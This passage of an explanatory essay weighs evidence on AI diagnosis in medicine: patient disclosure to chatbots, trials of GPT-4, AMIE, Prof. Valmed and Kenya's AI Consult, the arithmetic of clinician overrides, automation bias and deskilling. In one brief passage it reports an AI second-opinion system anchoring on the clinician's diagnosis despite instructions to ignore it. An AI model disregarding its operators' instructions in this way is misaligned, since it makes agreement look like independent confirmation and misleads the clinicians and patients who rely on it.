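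Factors other than embarrassment also affect what people report. According to idw, a German science news service, 500 people in a later study by Reis and colleagues, the one that Nagda's team cited, wrote reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms. Those who thought a chatbot would read their reports gave information that was less useful for judging urgency. Few people are ashamed of a headache, so they may have made less effort or expected the program to need less information. Bartsch, writing for the University of Würzburg, where Reis works, says the team recommends showing users examples of good reports and programming the AI to ask for missing details. AMIE already asks for such details, but this experiment didn't test how much of the missing information those questions could recover.

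The conflicting results may partly reflect what the researchers measured. Lucas's participants answered an interviewer, whereas Alsaad's predicted how they would behave. But *Measuring the "Interaction Gap" in Drama Therapy with AI* (2026) notes that some controlled studies found no difference in how deeply people disclose, and suggests that disclosure depends on anonymity, whether the program has a face or body, and what users expect. Mrs Dale might find it easier to admit to a machine that she had ignored the surgeon's instructions about her tablets, or she might not bother to mention it.

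A program can afford to hear a little less if it makes better use of what it hears. Let s be the share of patients who disclose a decisive fact, a the diagnostician's accuracy with that fact, and b the accuracy without it:

overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time when a patient tells her a key fact and 50% of the time otherwise. If 80% of patients tell her, she is right in 74% of cases. A program that is right 90% of the time with the fact and 50% without it would match her if 60% of patients told it. If fewer did, it would do worse despite being better at interpretation. The figures are invented, but they show why tests in which patients disclose the same facts to both can favor the one that would do worse in practice.

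### Having someone to answer for the advice

Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people hold back because they see AI as lacking accountability and moral responsibility. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the Boston patients' doubts about whether AMIE would keep their information confidential. A patient who tells a doctor about drug use has some idea of the rules that bind the doctor, but may not know which company stores a chat with an AI or for how long.

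Accountability can also affect how clinicians diagnose. A doctor who will have to explain a missed clot has a reason to look again before sending Mrs Dale home, although fear of blame may also lead the doctor to order needless scans. A program doesn't face this pressure, but its owner could lose money and reputation, so a hospital or company could accept responsibility for the program's errors without a doctor having made the diagnosis. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* argues that a responsible professional should remain identifiable whenever advice requires clinical judgement. This argument is about how to organise care, so it would still apply if the program were the better diagnostician.

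Yang and Liu (2026), in *The Warmth of Medicine*, add that patients watch doctors too. They judge from a doctor's words and manner whether she is careful or reckless and whether she will take responsibility if things go wrong. Patients can't yet observe AI in this way, which is a real difference. But doctors' confidence is as poor a guide to their accuracy as AMIE's was, so a patient who relies on a confident manner may trust the wrong doctor.

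### Choosing what to do after the diagnosis

After a scan shows a clot, the patient and her doctor still have to choose a treatment she will keep taking. Andrew Parsons, a physician who studies such decisions, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that diagnosing means fitting a patient into a category, whereas managing an illness means setting priorities. He thinks programs are good at diagnosis because it is largely pattern recognition.

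Two patients with the same diagnosis can need different treatment if they value the outcomes differently. Suppose that after the first few months, continuing a blood thinner would prevent 30 clots among 1,000 people like Mrs Dale and cause 10 serious bleeds. If she thinks a bleed would be twice as bad as a clot, the 10 bleeds are equivalent to 20 clots, so she should continue. If she thinks a bleed would be four times as bad, they are equivalent to 40 clots, so she should stop. A dislike of daily tablets would be another reason to stop. No scan or panel of experts can determine how she weighs a bleed against a clot, which makes such decisions hard to use for training or testing a program. The forecast's second premise, that programs learn best where someone can check the answers, is therefore especially relevant here.

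The Boston study is the best comparison of management plans for real patients. AMIE wrote a plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. The researchers extracted the clinicians' plans from the notes, and a program put both into the same format. Three physicians then rated each plan. The clinicians' plans scored higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004). The plans did not differ significantly in appropriateness (p = 0.1) or safety (p = 1.0), though the study was small.

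The clinicians' lead may reflect better judgement, but they also had more information than AMIE, which had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues say this limited information probably led AMIE to consider more diseases, as it should have, and so to propose less economical plans. A doctor who has pressed on an abdomen and found it soft can skip a scan that a program working from a chat would have to recommend.

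Local knowledge may also have helped the clinicians, who presumably knew which tests their clinic could do that afternoon and which specialist had a three-month waiting list. Most of the graders worked at the same hospital, so they could recognise a plan that would work there. AMIE could learn much of this from a list of services and waiting times. Programs can also economise when given a budget, as Microsoft's MAI-DxO did. Researchers could separate judgement from access to information by giving AMIE the record, the examination findings and the list of services, and seeing whether the gap closes.

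Even that experiment wouldn't test decisions that depend on the patient's values. The graders judged written plans and didn't ask whether each one suited the patient. The researchers had also told AMIE to leave treatment decisions to the clinician, so it had little chance to find out what patients wanted.

Several physicians in Kolata (2026), *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, say this knowledge will remain theirs. Jeffrey Linder, an internist at Northwestern, says doctors get to know patients' values and families over time. Joshua Steinberg, a family doctor, expects to remain "the expert on my patients" even if an AI has read all the medical literature. They may be right about patients they have seen for years. But this knowledge is a less likely explanation for the Boston result, because the clinician there was not always the patient's usual doctor.

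### Presence or technique

Yang and Liu, two hospital physicians in Shanghai, make the fullest case that some of a doctor's work can't be handed over to AI. They accept that chatbots have matched or beaten clinicians for empathy in text, but object that the studies mostly covered single exchanges judged by outsiders. Nobody has tested whether patients would still prefer a machine after months of difficult treatment, or when they are dying. A doctor who sees a patient's eyes redden at bad news can slow down and take the patient's hand. Yang and Liu argue that this gesture reflects the doctor's moral commitment to stay with the patient through the illness.

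The objection to the evidence is sound, but it doesn't show that doctors would do better. The claim that AI can't understand a mother's anguish relies on the stricter definition of empathy, which requires feeling. If patients value being with someone who feels for them, a program can't match a doctor by improving its wording. Doctors would then have an advantage because they are human, but it wouldn't necessarily make their diagnoses better.

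John Lantos, a paediatrician and bioethicist, came to nearly the opposite view after falling ill. He writes in *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding* that he had repeated runs of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. His cardiologists offered a pacemaker, an implanted defibrillator or drugs, but did not make clear which was right for him. One told him he was in "an evidence-free zone". Lantos then asked ChatGPT to explain his prognosis first as an optimist and then as a pessimist. The optimistic answer was that many patients like him live for decades with treatment, and the pessimistic one was that his chance of surviving ten years was well below average. He found both honest, and could ask for sources and go through them at his own pace.

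Lantos credits his doctors with excellent technical work. They destroyed some scar tissue in his heart and implanted a monitor, and the abnormal rhythm stopped. But he found the chatbot better at helping him understand what was happening. If his experience is typical, he writes, AI will be "both the brains and the heart" of medicine and doctors will insert the stents. Khosla had expected machines to make the diagnosis and humane people to provide the care. In Lantos's scenario, machines also provide the care and people do the manual procedures, which is closer to the order Moravec's argument implies.

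Lantos's case is a strong counterexample to the idea that only a person can help a frightened patient think, but it is weaker evidence of how well chatbots will help other patients. Lantos is a doctor who knew what to ask, and he already had the results of his specialists' tests. Members of the public in Bean's experiment had neither his training nor a confirmed diagnosis, and they did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources. Lantos also thought to ask for both versions of his prognosis. A patient who asked only for the optimistic one could make a worse decision while feeling better informed.

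Some doctors already use chatbots to learn how to hold such conversations. Kolata describes Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, who practises with one before discussing a feeding tube with a dying patient. Chen plays the patient while the chatbot plays the doctor, and then they swap. The chatbot's wording is so good that it makes him uncomfortable, but he still talks to the patient himself.

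The relationship Linder and Steinberg describe also requires a regular doctor, which many people don't have. Isaac Kohane of Harvard told Kolata that when a new colleague asked him to recommend a primary care doctor in Boston, he couldn't find a practice that was taking patients, so the colleague's alternative to a chatbot would have been waiting for an opening.

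## Whether a clinician improves on the machine's answer

Patients who have a doctor are unlikely to get a diagnosis from a machine alone. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both want AI to advise and a physician to decide. This may not be safer than relying on either alone, because a second opinion can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When an override helps

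Suppose a program says whether each of 100 patients has a clot, and is right about 90 of them. A doctor reviews the answers and overrides 20. Each override either corrects an error or spoils a correct answer, so

final number correct = 90 + errors corrected − correct answers spoiled

The program made only 10 errors, so at least 10 of the 20 overrides must spoil a correct answer. Even if the doctor catches every error, the final number is still 90. As with the older formulas, she can improve on the program only if more than half of her overrides are right, and here that means overriding it less often:

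| Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 94 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 88 |

With more than two possible diagnoses, a clinician who overrides the program can replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Overrides improve accuracy only if the clinician is right more often than the program when they disagree.

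A good doctor can easily fail this test. If she would be right about 80 of 100 patients by herself, the program is right about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 26 patients and she will be right about only 8 of those. If the program improves to 98, they will disagree about 21 and she will be right about one or two. To do better, she has to know when to overrule the program, and that usually takes a fact the program lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

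The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for dangerous diseases. In the Belgian study of sick children, acting on gut feelings that contradicted the doctors' first assessment would have corrected two answers and made about 44 correct ones wrong. That is still worthwhile if missing a serious infection is more than 22 times as bad as an unnecessary second opinion, which it surely is.

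### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

The trial that cast the most doubt on the usual plan took place in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual reference works or the reference works alone, with 25 in each group. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, adapted from unpublished real cases so that GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps.

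The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, it scored 92%, well above the physicians who had used it.

The 92% is GPT-4's share of the available points, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. Graders awarded points for each relevant finding, which favours a program that can write out a full answer in seconds over a physician with ten minutes per case. The researchers had also refined their prompt and included the whole case in it. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 16 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 used such chatbots less than once a month or had never used one. GPT-4's result came from only three attempts at each case, so its true lead over the physicians without it could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. For the final diagnosis alone, the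 physicians with GPT-4 did somewhat better than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Changing how doctors and programs work together

Several of the same researchers then tested two orders of working with AI in a trial of 70 clinicians (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Some read the AI's opinion before analysing the case. Others gave the AI their own working diagnosis and asked for a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed more accurately than clinicians without AI, and those who read the AI's opinion first were faster and better at proposing next steps.

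When the AI went second, it often based its analysis on the clinician's diagnosis, even though the researchers had told it to ignore that diagnosis. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI may have just copied the clinician. Software could prevent this by hiding the clinician's diagnosis until the AI has answered.

It is easier for a clinician using AI to outperform unaided clinicians than to outperform the AI alone. In a trial with medical students, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with an LLM were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the LLM alone. The students with an LLM took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other students, and may have used the extra time to question the model's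 answers.

### Certified software that saved time

Two of those researchers, Schlicker and Knitza, also worked on ALLIANCE, a trial with physicians that had a different result. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server medRxiv at the end of August 2026. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, a medical LLM that has been certified for sale in the European Union since March 2025.

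According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published cases of rare rheumatic disease. One patient was a 61-year-old man with hearing loss, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. They answered unaided, then half consulted Prof. Valmed. The others could use anything except an LLM, according to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results before and after:

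| Measure | Physicians with Prof. Valmed | Physicians with usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% | |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | |

The difference in top-three accuracy was not statistically significant. The physicians with Prof. Valmed were almost exactly as accurate as the software itself, as we would expect if most of them simply adopted its answers. Exploratory analyses also pointed to substantial over-reliance. We can learn little from the trial about how good the software is, because it used only three cases and a program that always got one right and the other two wrong would also score 33.3%.

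Saving nearly two minutes per case without losing accuracy is a benefit. But the physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap grew from 17 to 24 points. An overconfident doctor is less likely to order the test that would disprove a diagnosis.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

None of these trials involved a patient who could get better or worse. The best evidence on how patients fare comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its program, AI Consult, uses an LLM to read what the clinician types into the record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. OpenAI, which helped run the first study, describes the program as a safety net that activates only when there might be an error. The clinician can ignore it.

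That study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At that rate, the program would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. The result depended on fitting the program into clinicians' normal work and encouraging them to use it, which the British practices with AI stethoscopes seem to have lacked.

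Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patients' health in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the program and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not.

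After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction changed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, so differences between clinics had distorted the raw figures. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with AI Consult, and at another only 90 of 675 did. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, and the data were compatible with effects from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

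*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* uses the trial to argue that better processes don't guarantee better outcomes. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as more appropriate when officers had AI, yet patients did not measurably benefit. The argument is right in general, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, perhaps five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Many of the illnesses would have cleared up under any treatment. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays might take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

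The trial also has rare figures on what clinicians do with a machine's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the AI's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 284 cases. Since the officers departed partly or completely from the advice in 805 cases, the panel would have supported at most about 35% of those departures.

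By that standard, the officers overrode the program far too often. But a panel can't know everything an officer knew. A mother might have said that she couldn't pay for a test, or that her child had already reacted badly to the recommended drug. If the officer didn't write this down, a sensible decision would look unjustified to the panel.

### The case for removing the doctor

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, the investor whose 2012 forecast started much of this argument. They say AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors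 at such a task, adding a doctor to catch its errors will probably make care worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two analyses of how well people work with AI. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI helped when the people were better at the task. When the AI was better, the pair did significantly worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. This pattern is to be expected, because the better the AI is, the less often a person who overrides it will be right.

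The essay also compares medicine with chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs. But a chess program has complete information about the position. A program working only from Mrs Dale's record would have lacked a relevant fact, because the record did not show that she had stopped taking her tablets.

The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. One exception is a 2023 trial in which a voice program adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients using the program reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That is a large benefit for real patients, but the trial compared the program only with standard care, so it doesn't show whether a doctor's supervision would have improved or worsened the program's results.

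Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Prasad, a physician who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend.

John Whyte, head of the AMA, objected that some of the cited studies were simulations and that others contradicted the essay, 凤凰网 reports. His example appears to be Bean's experiment, in which members of the public consulted chatbots. Emanuel replied that the essay was predicting what would be true in four years. That is a fair reply to complaints about today's models, but patients won't necessarily tell better models more.

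Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, accepts more of the argument than Whyte does. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he compares physicians to doormen, whose other services people notice only after an automatic door has replaced them.

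Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that Bean's participants were describing someone else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache" of the patient's life into a bad headache, a mistake Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real patient wouldn't make. They also cite K Health's 461 video visits, in which judges rated the program's advice above the doctors' final decisions, although the doctors had access to that advice. No other study has come as close to comparing AI alone with a doctor aided by AI in ordinary care. But the program could skip cases where its confidence was low, and the doctors still did better where they had information the program lacked.

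A comment published with Prasad's reply makes the best case for keeping a person involved. In trials like Goh's, somebody has already checked that every fact in the vignette is true, so the physician has no factual errors to correct. Real records contain errors, and the comment cites an experiment in which LLMs repeated or elaborated on a single planted falsehood in 50 to 82% of their outputs. This is a strong reason to have someone check the facts given to the program, but a much weaker reason to let that person overrule its conclusion once the facts are right.

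### Trusting too much and forgetting how

A checker who never overrides the machine is no use either. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to blame a physician for missing an AI's error when the AI was right the last 20 times. Twenty correct answers in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a program that is wrong in one case in ten will produce such a run about 12% of the time.

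Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes two experiments with deliberately bad advice. In one, from 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American clinicians diagnose cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

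Training may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its answers. In one case, the AI diagnosed the wrong nerve disease and cited a muscle test that didn't appear in the case. Physicians who could consult accurate advice in all six cases averaged 84.9%, and those who got flawed advice in three of them averaged 73.3%. If the whole difference arose in those three cases, their scores there were about 23 points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether physicians without the course would have done even worse.

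These results seem to conflict with research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a formula's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The *JAMA* essay cites this tendency, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The two effects may both be real, since older formulas produced only a number, whereas an LLM gives reasons in fluent prose that a doctor may find harder to dismiss. In either case, doctors do damage by misjudging which answers to override, as well as by overriding too many or too few.

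Doctors who rely on a program may also lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

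A fall of six points in three months is surprisingly large. The study was not a randomised trial, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The data were compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

Emanuel and colleagues treat doctors' loss of skill as a reason to expect the gap between AI and doctors to widen. For colonoscopy, it could equally be a reason for doctors to keep practising without AI, because a person still has to steer the camera and bring a growth into view before judging whether it is harmless or dangerous. The argument for letting a skill fade is stronger when the program can do the whole task, as in diabetic eye screening.

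### Which checks are worth keeping

When a doctor and a program look at the same scan and the program reads it better, most of the doctor's overrides will introduce errors. The exceptions are cases where the two tend to make different mistakes, as radiologists and AI seem to on mammograms. A hospital also has to check whether the program works on its own patients. Specialists could do this by comparing a random sample of the program's answers with biopsies or later diagnoses, which would show more than having a tired radiologist approve every scan.

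For record tasks, a clinician adds little by rereading the chart, because the program has already read all of it. The clinician can contribute more by checking whether the chart is accurate. Asking Mrs Dale about her tablets, or finding out when she last collected them from the pharmacy, gives the program information that isn't in the chart.

At the bedside, the clinician often knows something that the program doesn't, but she may do better to enter that fact than to overrule the answer. Suppose the program rates a clot as unlikely because the record lists a blood thinner, but the patient has stopped taking it. If the doctor enters this and the program raises its estimate, the disagreement is resolved. If the estimate stays low, the difference lies in how the same facts are weighed, and there the program is more likely to be right. A doctor who can't say why she is worried could record the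 worry itself, as the Wells score allows. For dangerous conditions, a hospital could let her order a scan that the program rates as unnecessary but require a second doctor to agree before she cancels one it recommends.

Treatment decisions need a different standard. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on Goh's trial, argue in a commentary that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, because patients' goals and circumstances differ from those of the patients in the studies behind the guidelines. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes them as saying "someone must answer for that deviation." If Mrs Dale would rather risk another clot than a serious bleed, a doctor who stops her blood thinner against the program's advice hasn't made an error, although a panel that saw only her notes might count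 it as one.
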